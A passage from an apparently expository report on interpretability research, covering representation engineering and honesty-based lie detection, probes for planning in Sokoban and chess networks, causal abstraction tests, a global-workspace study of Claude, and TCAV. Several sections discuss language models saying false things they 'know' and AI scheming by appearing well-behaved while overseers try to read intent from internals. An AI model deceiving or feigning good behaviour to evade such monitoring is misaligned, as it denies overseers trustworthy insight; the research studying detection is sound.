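*R*′ = *R* − (*R* · *v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*.

This operation removed politeness in the earlier example. A reading vector pushes every input in the same direction, so the researchers also tried a "contrast vector", which they calculate separately for each input by running it with two opposed prompts and taking the difference. This worked better but needed more than three times the computation. LoRRA, an alternative that needs less computation, trains a small set of additional weights to produce a similar shift.

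Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about a direction. Correlation experiments test whether it predicts the concept. Manipulation experiments strengthen or suppress it and look for an effect. Termination experiments remove it to see whether the model needs it, and recovery experiments remove the concept and then restore the direction to see whether it is sufficient. They rely mostly on correlation and manipulation. They also compared ways of finding a direction for utility (how good a situation is for someone). The direction found by logistic regression, a standard type of linear probe, predicted utility most accurately, but steering with it hardly changed the model's behaviour. Principal component analysis did well on the three tests they ran.

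Their main results are about honesty. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Three sizes of the language model LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32.3% when graded on the answer to which they assigned the highest probability. LAT, which reads a truthfulness direction from the same models, averaged 56.8% to 60.7%, depending on the inputs used to find that direction. Steering the middle-sized model towards honesty with contrast vectors raised its probability-based score from 35.9% to 54.0%.

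The researchers infer that the models often know the truth and dishonestly say something else. The gap shows that the activations contain better information about the right answer than the outputs do. Calling this dishonesty also assumes that the direction represents what the model believes, which is a stronger claim.

The paper's examples give some reason for caution. The lie detector built from the honesty vector also reacted when a model merely considered the consequences of lying. A detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs. Zou and colleagues say this may mean that the detector doesn't reliably track intent, "if one exists". As in the message-length example, the vector may have picked up things that usually accompany immorality.

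A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes the field as having two steps, reading a representation and then using it for control. It says that representation engineering, unlike mechanistic interpretability, doesn't try to take the network apart into units. It also presents representation engineering as different from probing, but that difference is smaller. Zou and colleagues list linear probes among the options for the third step of LAT, so their work differs from an ordinary probing study mainly in the design of the inputs and the use of the result for control.

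### The case for starting at the top

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the representation engineering paper, has since argued that researchers should largely give up on the bottom-up approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) first compare AI to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Scientists who study such systems look for regularities at a higher level, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same.

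They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model probably wouldn't have needed to be so large.

This argument seems to count against top-down work at least as much. A single direction for honesty is a far shorter description of a model than the indirect-object circuit, so it presumably leaves out more. The harmless uses of "use the gun" are an unusual case of this kind. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that top-down explanations aren't meant to be complete, but mechanistic researchers could say the same about their own explanations, and many do.

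The article's third argument is the track record. Its examples include:

- Saliency maps, some of which barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until the researchers tried a different dataset.
- A months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which found components for one task that worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
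- Sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Google DeepMind reduced its work on them in 2025.

The Chinchilla and sparse autoencoder results are disappointing for mechanistic research. Saliency maps are an odd inclusion on the list, since Olah meant the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude them. Hendrycks and Hiscott also don't review representation engineering the same way. They list its successes, such as making models more honest and harder to attack, but don't say how often it failed.

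Their remaining argument is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so the organisation of the parts must matter more than the individual parts. Zou and colleagues had gone further and called such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit suggest otherwise, because they explain a similar kind of robustness in terms of a circuit. Robustness therefore doesn't show that a model has no circuits, though it does make them harder to find.

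One reader of the article questioned the division. He reported a study of a three-billion-parameter language model in which 13 of 15 features from a sparse autoencoder had almost no effect when removed one at a time. Three of the five groups of features that tended to be active together had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is an unreviewed comment about one model, but it describes how a bottom-up tool could lead to the population-level patterns that top-down researchers look for.

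### Plans in a box-pushing game

Research on planning in games gives a better idea of what top-down work can achieve, because in a game we can say precisely what a plan would be. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and because boxes can't be pulled, a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", which means its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves. Similar agents were already known to solve more puzzles when given extra time before their first move, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

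Bush and colleagues define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and choosing actions accordingly. They tested for each part in turn.

The researchers began by guessing which concepts a planner would need. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five values: up, down, left, right and never. They trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 activations at the corresponding position in a layer. The probes had only 160 parameters each, so they could compute little themselves, and they far outperformed probes given only the board.

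When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the agent seemed to abandon an obvious route that wouldn't work and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the routes became better predictions of what it later did. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is the weakest part of the case, because it comes mostly from looking at examples.

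To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector to those at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Intervention | Success with trained probes, by layer | Success with random vectors, by layer |
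|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

The results for boxes are weaker, especially in the first layer, but still well above the baseline. Unlike the maze experiments, this study shows that the network uses the information the probes found. In appendices, the researchers also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it remains an open question whether agents in general learn to plan in environments in general.

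Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the co-authors, discussed a closely related Sokoban network on the podcast AXRP. His group had noticed that it often paced without pushing any boxes, mostly at the start of a puzzle. When they gave it extra processing time, much of the pacing disappeared, which suggests that the network had learned to pace to get more processing time. This high-level finding required little more than watching the agent and controlling how long it ran.

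Garriga-Alonso hoped that studying a small planner would help researchers recognise goals and scheming in larger models. He had expected planning to have a recognisable pattern, in which the network scores several possible futures and picks the one with the highest score. By the time of the interview he was less sure, because an AI might scheme without much planning, since deciding to look well-behaved for now takes little thought. He also thought that trained networks probably have other motives alongside a main goal, such as a preference for going right.

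### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong chess network considers future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. They studied the network in Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, without the search program that normally accompanies it. The network has 15 layers and separate activations for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't, assuming these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

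They guessed that Leela stores information about a future move on the squares involved in it. The move that matters most is the third, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. Three experiments supported the guess:

- Activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, and copied activations from the changed position into the original one, a square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged only 0.55.
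- Attention. One attention head often passed information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this single connection to zero cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections together had much less effect.
- Probing. A simple probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed 15% on a network with random weights.

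Jenner and colleagues don't describe Leela's full algorithm, and they didn't test whether it compares alternative lines of play, which they would call search. They also chose positions where look-ahead was likely. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later reported that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves, although this depends heavily on the position.

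More recently, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela would make if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

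Look-ahead still worked in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects from the interventions. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these positions.

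These results complicate the plan of reading an AI's intentions from its internals. An overseer who found the winning sacrifice in Leela's middle layers would have found a causally active representation of a future move, but would still have predicted the wrong move. Leela does look ahead, but that doesn't fully explain how it chooses moves. Its competing preference for safety also fits the commenters' doubts about a single internal objective better than it fits the simplest version of Colognese and Jose's account.

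### Tan's objections

Tan liked the Sokoban and chess research and had considered joining it, but he doubted that positive results from small game-playing networks would carry over to language models. He worried that language models might not represent goals cleanly, and that goals might instead be spread through the weights and entangled with everything else.

The commenter who had asked about high-level interpretability agreed with the worry but drew the opposite conclusion. If networks can represent a goal in many different ways, the commenter argued, a researcher who starts from the components of one network risks learning only about that network. The properties that make something a goal should still distinguish it from the rest of the system, and a researcher who understood them could look for them in any network. This is a reasonable argument for defining goals first, but it doesn't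 show that the properties will be specific enough to search for, and the ones Colognese and Jose derived were not specific enough.

Tan also suggested that a system might not represent a goal state at all. It could simply choose whichever action has the highest value at each step:

*a*\* = argmax *V*(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the current situation, *a* ranges over the available actions, and *V* is a learned estimate of how good each action is. Such a system never needs to represent where it will end up. This is a problem for probes that look for a target's location, but less so for Colognese and Jose's definition, under which *V* itself would be the objective. The difficulty would be to work out from *V* which outcomes it favours, and nobody in the maze experiments tried to do that.

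Another objection was that probes impose the researcher's categories on the model, which may use different ones. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts in advance. Their interventions show that the agent uses something closely related to these concepts, so the categories weren't arbitrary, but they can't rule out other important concepts that the researchers didn't think of. In Leela, for example, a researcher who probed only for future moves would have missed the preference for safety.

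Tan added that these studies weren't really "unsupervised", as the commenter had called them, because the researchers probed an agent only after observing it behave purposefully. The commenter replied that being unsupervised was the aim, but conceded that "in practice, we're nowhere near that".

They disagreed more sharply about abstractions such as truth. Tan expected models to represent the most useful abstractions especially well, particularly honesty, since developers train for it. The commenter thought researchers often capture the first part of such a concept, which looks impressive, but then struggle to capture the rest. The direction they find might mix several things or cover only part of what the model uses, and it would stop working if anyone trained a model against it. The evidence from representation engineering fits both views. Directions found from a few examples work across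 several datasets, as Tan would expect, but they also activate on harmless talk of guns.

### A target or a direction of work

"High-level" can describe what researchers are looking for or where they start. Colognese and Jose's definition includes both, as high-level structures and a top-down approach. The two often go together, but Tan described mechanistic interpretability as a bottom-up way of answering top-down questions, which means it has a high-level target but starts from low-level details.

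| Study | Target | Starting point | What its authors call the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colognese and Jose | Objectives | A definition of an objective | High-level interpretability |
| Zou and colleagues | Honesty, utility, risk and others | Contrasting inputs | Representation engineering, top-down transparency |
| Bush and colleagues | Plans | A definition of planning and two guessed concepts | Concept-based method, "mechanistic evidence" |
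| Jenner and colleagues | Look-ahead | A guess about where future moves are stored | Study using mechanistic tools |

All four studies start from an idea about a high-level target, but only one uses the term "high-level interpretability". Bush and colleagues describe their study as both concept-based and mechanistic. Jenner and colleagues start with a question about look-ahead and end with one connection in one attention head, so their approach is top-down but their results are partly low-level.

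A difference in target is substantive by this report's test, because a claim about a plan and a claim about an attention head explain different things and different evidence would refute them. A difference in direction alone usually isn't substantive, because the same claim needs the same evidence however researchers reached it. If one team studied Leela's attention heads, another started from a theory of planning, and both concluded that Leela looks ahead, they would have to defend that claim with the same interventions. Direction could still matter if it affects what researchers find. Someone who starts from a list of concepts may overlook a preference for safety that isn't on it, and someone who starts from the components may never recognise a plan spread across hundreds of them.

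## What counts as a higher level, and how it is tested

A plan that involves hundreds of components is high-level in two ways. It takes up a large part of the network, and calling it a plan leaves out most of what those components do. The two don't always go together, and cognitive scientists use "level" in yet another way. Someone who calls an explanation "higher-level" could mean any of these:

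- Size: how much of the network the explanation covers, from one neuron up to the whole model.
- Abstraction: how much detail the explanation leaves out.
- Marr's levels: whether the explanation concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, or the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed this division.

The size of the part being described doesn't determine how abstract the description is. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can mistake an apple for a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on the apple. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, report that researchers explained this mistake by finding "high-level neurons" that respond to both images and text. A neuron is about the smallest component of a model, but these neurons represent something abstract. A printout of every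 weight in CLIP would cover the whole model without being abstract, because it would leave nothing out.

Circuits are intermediate in size but have no fixed level of abstraction, because a researcher can describe the same attention heads by listing their weights or by saying that they copy a name. Kästner and Crook count anything that serves a specific function as a component, including neurons, circuits and distributed representations, so they don't limit mechanistic explanation to small parts. They want a "holistic" explanation, one that captures a trained model's entire functional structure. Existing "global" methods fall well short of this. For example, a plot of how one input feature affects a model's outputs covers the whole model but shows nothing about its structure.

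### Marr's levels

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers should adopt Marr's levels, which brain scientists already use widely. It uses a cash register to explain the levels. The two politeness networks also fit these levels.

| Level | Cash register | Politeness networks |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem does the system solve? | It adds | Both label a message "polite" if it contains either phrase |
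| Algorithmic: what steps and representations does it use? | Decimal digits, starting with the smallest and carrying | The first adds two indicators; the second counts the phrases and subtracts 1 if both are present |
| Implementation: which parts carry out the steps? | Mechanical parts or silicon circuits | Particular neurons and weights |

The two networks match at the computational level and differ at the other two. A copy of the first network with its neurons in a different order would differ from the original only in implementation.

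Marr's levels don't depend on the size of what is being studied. A researcher can ask what problem a single neuron solves (in the second network, *b* detects whether both phrases are present) or describe the implementation of an entire model. He et al. place circuit studies at the implementation level. That seems too narrow for the indirect-object circuit, whose explanation also includes an algorithm.

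He and colleagues draw several lessons from neuroscience. One is that a complete wiring diagram doesn't by itself explain behavior, as neuroscientists found after mapping every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*. Another is that the levels constrain each other. Knowing the problem narrows the search for algorithms, and knowing the parts rules out algorithms that those parts couldn't run. He and colleagues also suggest that each study should state the level of its main claim. "This model can complete grammatical sentences" is a computational claim, while "these neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural" is a claim about implementation.

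They apply the scheme to deception. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and what determines whether it lies. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the system represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they would ask which layers or attention heads are involved. They think past research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. Jose's experience supports this view, because he looked for a network's objective before working out what an objective would look like.

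### Checking a high-level description against a network

Marr's levels help to sort claims, but they don't provide a way to test whether a network really uses a proposed algorithm. Causal abstraction does. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to language models in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and developed a general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The method has three ingredients:

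- A high-level causal model, which is a small set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others.
- A map that assigns each variable to a part of the network.
- Interchange interventions, which test whether the variable and its assigned part behave alike.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines an interchange intervention as running the model on a "base" input while setting chosen variables to the values they would have had for a second, "source" input.

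Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. We guess that it first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and then outputs *S* + *z*, and that a particular group of neurons holds *S*. We can test this with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6):

1. Work out the prediction. The source gives *S* = 4 + 5 = 9, and the base gives *z* = 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.
2. Run the network on the source and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
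3. Run the network on the base, but replace the activations of those neurons with the stored ones.
4. Compare the output with 12. If it is still 6, the correct answer for the base, the swap had no effect and the guess about these neurons fails.

One successful swap isn't enough to show that the neurons hold *x* + *y*. If they held *y* + *z*, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12, and if they held *x* + *z*, it would give 2 + 10, which is 12 again. The results are the same because each number in the source is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base. With the source (4, 6, 9), the three hypotheses predict 13, 16 and 15, so the test can distinguish them.

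Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's) / (all pairs tested).

If 900 of 1,000 pairs match, the IIA is 0.9. If every possible pair matched, the IIA would be 1, and the high-level model would describe the network exactly for these interventions. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers who study large networks aim for an approximate match. The choice of pairs affects the score, because a swap that shouldn't change the output is easy to pass. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore counted only interventions that did change the output.

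A variable can correspond to directions in activation space rather than whole neurons. Distributed alignment search, a later method from Geiger's group, learns a rotation of that space and treats some of the rotated coordinates as the variable. It adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs the causal model predicts, and researchers then measure IIA on new pairs.

### The same test for a circuit and a high-level claim

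Activation patching can serve as an interchange intervention, so researchers can test a circuit and a high-level description in the same way. For example, we can describe the first politeness network with a causal model that has one variable, "polite", which determines the label. If we assign this variable to h₁ and h₂ together, every swap gives the right result. A more detailed causal model has two variables, *P* for "please" and *T* for "thank you", and outputs "polite" if either is 1. If we assign *P* to h₁ and *T* to h₂, this model also passes every test. The same kind of evidence therefore supports both the one-variable model, which is a high-level description, and the two-variable model, which is close to a description of the circuit.

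The one-variable model also passes on the second network, but the two-variable model fails no matter how flexible the map is. In this network, a message with only "please" and a message with only "thank you" produce the same activations, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Suppose we replace *P* in both messages with its value from a source message that has neither phrase. The causal model predicts "not polite" for the first message and "polite" for the second, but the network must give both the same label, because their activations are the same before the swap and therefore after it.

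Causal tests can distinguish networks that no behavioural test can, provided the causal model is detailed enough. A causal model with a single variable makes fewer predictions, so its tests are easier to pass. By this report's test, "high-level" and "circuit-level" still mark a substantive difference in what the work explains, but there is no reason to hold the two kinds of work to different standards of evidence.

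### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of the same network can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried two strategies, roughly bottom-up and top-down.

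The bottom-up strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The researchers found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. For each circuit, they looked for readings consistent with its activations, where a reading treats the neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

The top-down strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

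The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the bottom-up strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the top-down one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

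Some of these explanations may not conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network could compute a sum in one layer and carry it unchanged to the next, so both locations would be right. The finding that two different algorithms passed is harder to dismiss.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Researchers who do want one explanation could prefer the simplest, but in these experiments simplicity didn't narrow the choice to one. A stricter test could require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component. Méloux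 and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might not have this problem of multiple explanations, but they think anyone who believes this should explain why the problem would disappear.

### Maps that do the network's work

The second difficulty concerns the map between the algorithm and the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, a network that solves a task will pass the test for any algorithm that solves the same task. They make some further assumptions:

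- There are at most countably many possible inputs, which is true of text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, if no information is lost, a flexible map can compute the input from the activations, and then compute the value that any variable in the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, it can convert the new values back into activations that lead to the required answer. The map itself computes the algorithm, as an overly powerful probe can. The theorem doesn't apply to the second politeness network because that network loses the information about which phrase was present.

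Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice, using the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of language models. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn the task, while those with 160 and 410 million do. Yet with a flexible non-linear map, models of every size reached an IIA of 100% before any training, when their weights were still random and they could not have learned to find the indirect object.

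Flexible maps don't always succeed, though. In another experiment, small networks had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, with equal vectors in both pairs or unequal vectors in both. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first copies one of the four vectors, and its IIA stayed around 50% even with a non-linear map. They think their map was not powerful enough. They also stress that the theorem only proves that a perfect map exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs.

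An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task, as scores on a good test should. But allowing only linear maps is justified only if networks represent the relevant variables linearly, and an IIA score can't establish that they do.

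*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the linear assumption, reporting no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. It also mentions counterexamples in other networks, including small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The lack of counterexamples in language models is only moderate evidence, because most studies have searched with linear maps and could have missed them. With any kind of map, it is useful to run the same test on an untrained network, because if that network also passes, the result is little evidence of what training produced.

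### A global workspace in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes the much more ambitious high-level claim that Anthropic's Claude models have something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and a person can report information and reason with it once it enters a workspace that all these processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

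Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activations *h*_ℓ would affect the final layer's activations, at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ.

The "Jacobian lens" multiplies a layer's activations by this matrix, then applies the model's usual final step for choosing words. The result is a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say. The lens also gives a direction in activation space for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The "J-space" is the set of all activations that combine a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

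The lens picks out directions that affect the model's output, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes its reports. The experiments on reasoning are more informative. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

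This resembles an interchange intervention in which the high-level causal model is "description → animal → number of legs" and the swap changes the middle variable. However, the swap exchanges two directions, whereas a strict interchange intervention copies activations from a source input. Sutter and colleagues' objection also applies less to this result, because the map is linear and the researchers didn't train it to make the swaps succeed.

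A further experiment tested whether the J-space has a special role or is just one of many places that hold the same information. The researchers found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the concept's J-space values fixed.

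They also tested whether different processes can read the same representation. They replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed accordingly. In a wider set of 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer came first in 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find.

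Other processes don't seem to depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each point in the text, across a broad range of layers, cut accuracy on two-step reasoning to near zero but barely affected tasks such as classifying sentiment.

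These experiments are good evidence that a small set of word-related directions carries many of the intermediate steps in the models' reasoning. Calling this set a global workspace requires more evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that the layers that process each position in the text amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and that some attention heads specialise in passing J-space content between positions. Both results fit the idea of a shared workspace. But the researchers found no clearly separate specialised processes, and a language model has no equivalent of the feedback loops that global workspace theory describes in the brain, at least within a single pass through its layers.

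Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, commented on the work while it was in progress. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Its experiments therefore weren't all fixed in advance, but some reflect questions from people who know the theory well.

In Marr's terms, the workspace claim is mainly algorithmic, since it concerns how the model represents information and makes it available for further steps. The measurements of layers and attention heads concern implementation. Gurnee and colleagues describe their evidence as "extensive mechanistic experiments", but they haven't traced the circuits that bring a concept into the J-space and can't predict which tasks will use it. They warn that a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without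 using the J-space.

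## Concept-based interpretability, explaining with human concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tied directions in Claude's activations to single words, which are natural candidates for concepts. Concept-based interpretability aims to make this kind of link, explaining a model in terms a person would recognise, such as "striped" or "beard". Much of the work comes from computer vision, where older methods explained a decision by individual pixels, which mean little to people. Some researchers test an existing network for a concept they have chosen. Others use an algorithm to look for concepts in an existing network, or build a new network that must predict concepts before it answers.

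### Competing definitions of a concept

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, think that a precise definition is hard to give. They list three properties instead:

- Meaningfulness: each example means something on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A patch of fur can qualify, but a single pixel can't.
- Coherency: the examples look alike, and they differ from examples of other concepts.
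- Importance: the concept has to be present for the model to predict the class correctly.

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) compares several other definitions. An earlier survey by Poeta and colleagues defined concepts as high-level input features that people can interpret and that matter to the model's decisions. The most common definition, which Lee and colleagues adopt, is broader and covers any notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Researchers in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as logical rules, treat a concept as a predicate with definite relations to other predicates. For example, a head is part of a person, so a model that detects a head should also indicate that a person is present.

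These definitions give different results in real cases. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van. People can name it, and patches of it look alike, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that it wasn't important to a network's recognition of police vans. So asphalt is a concept in the natural-language sense, but for this class it doesn't meet Ghorbani and colleagues' third condition or Poeta and colleagues' definition. A network that detects heads without connecting them to people has a concept in the natural-language sense but not in the logical one.

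If a concept must by definition be important to the model, researchers testing whether a network uses a person's gender to recognise an apron can't know whether gender is a concept until they have finished the experiment. They also couldn't report that the network doesn't use the concept, because that would be a contradiction. Anyone who tests for concepts therefore needs a definition that leaves importance out, so that they can measure it separately.

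The meaning of importance isn't obvious either. Ghorbani and colleagues give the object that the network is supposed to predict as an example of something necessary. Yet in the network they studied, the most important concept for recognising basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. A picture of basketball doesn't have to include a jersey, so importance here can only mean importance to this network.

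### Testing a network for a chosen concept

The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a researcher would:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The striped pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and for one class Kim and colleagues used just 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.
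2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra picture *x*, calculate how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along *v*.
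5. Count the zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative. If *f*(*x*) is the activations at the chosen layer and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score, it is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

The result of step 5 is then

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures).

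If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive derivative for "striped", the score is 0.8. Each of those 80 pictures counts equally, however small its derivative, so the score doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

The score also needs a baseline, because even a direction learned from two sets of random pictures gets a score. Such scores average about 0.5, but a single one can be far from that, since the gradients for similar pictures often point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues retrain the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. Later researchers also compare them with the scores of random vectors. If the stripe vectors' scores stay near 0.8 while those of random vectors scatter around 0.5, the network is probably sensitive to stripes. If the stripe vectors' scores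 vary just as widely, the 0.8 was due to chance.

The politeness network shows why one run isn't enough. Its final neuron adds h₁ and h₂, so the gradient is (1, 1, 0) for every message. The ideal vector for message length is (0, 0, 1), which gives a derivative of 0. But if "please" happens to be slightly more common in the long messages than in the random ones, the vector might be (0.05, 0, 1). The derivative is then 0.05 for every polite message, and the TCAV score is 1. If "please" is slightly rarer, the derivative might be −0.05, which gives a score of 0. Message length has no effect on the network, but a single run could suggest a strong effect in either direction.

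Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. They found the same pattern in images, tables, text and multimodal data. The TCAV score, however, can keep varying as *N* grows if many inputs have a derivative of zero. In the politeness network, more random examples would shrink the 0.05 towards 0, but its sign would still be random. Averaging over more runs does help, and here it would bring the score close to 0.5, which correctly indicates no consistent effect.

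Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could control. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across the bottom. The captions were always right for one network and wrong at different rates for the others, so each could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. All four recognised cabs well and had high TCAV scores for the cab picture. For cucumbers, accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the training captions became less reliable.

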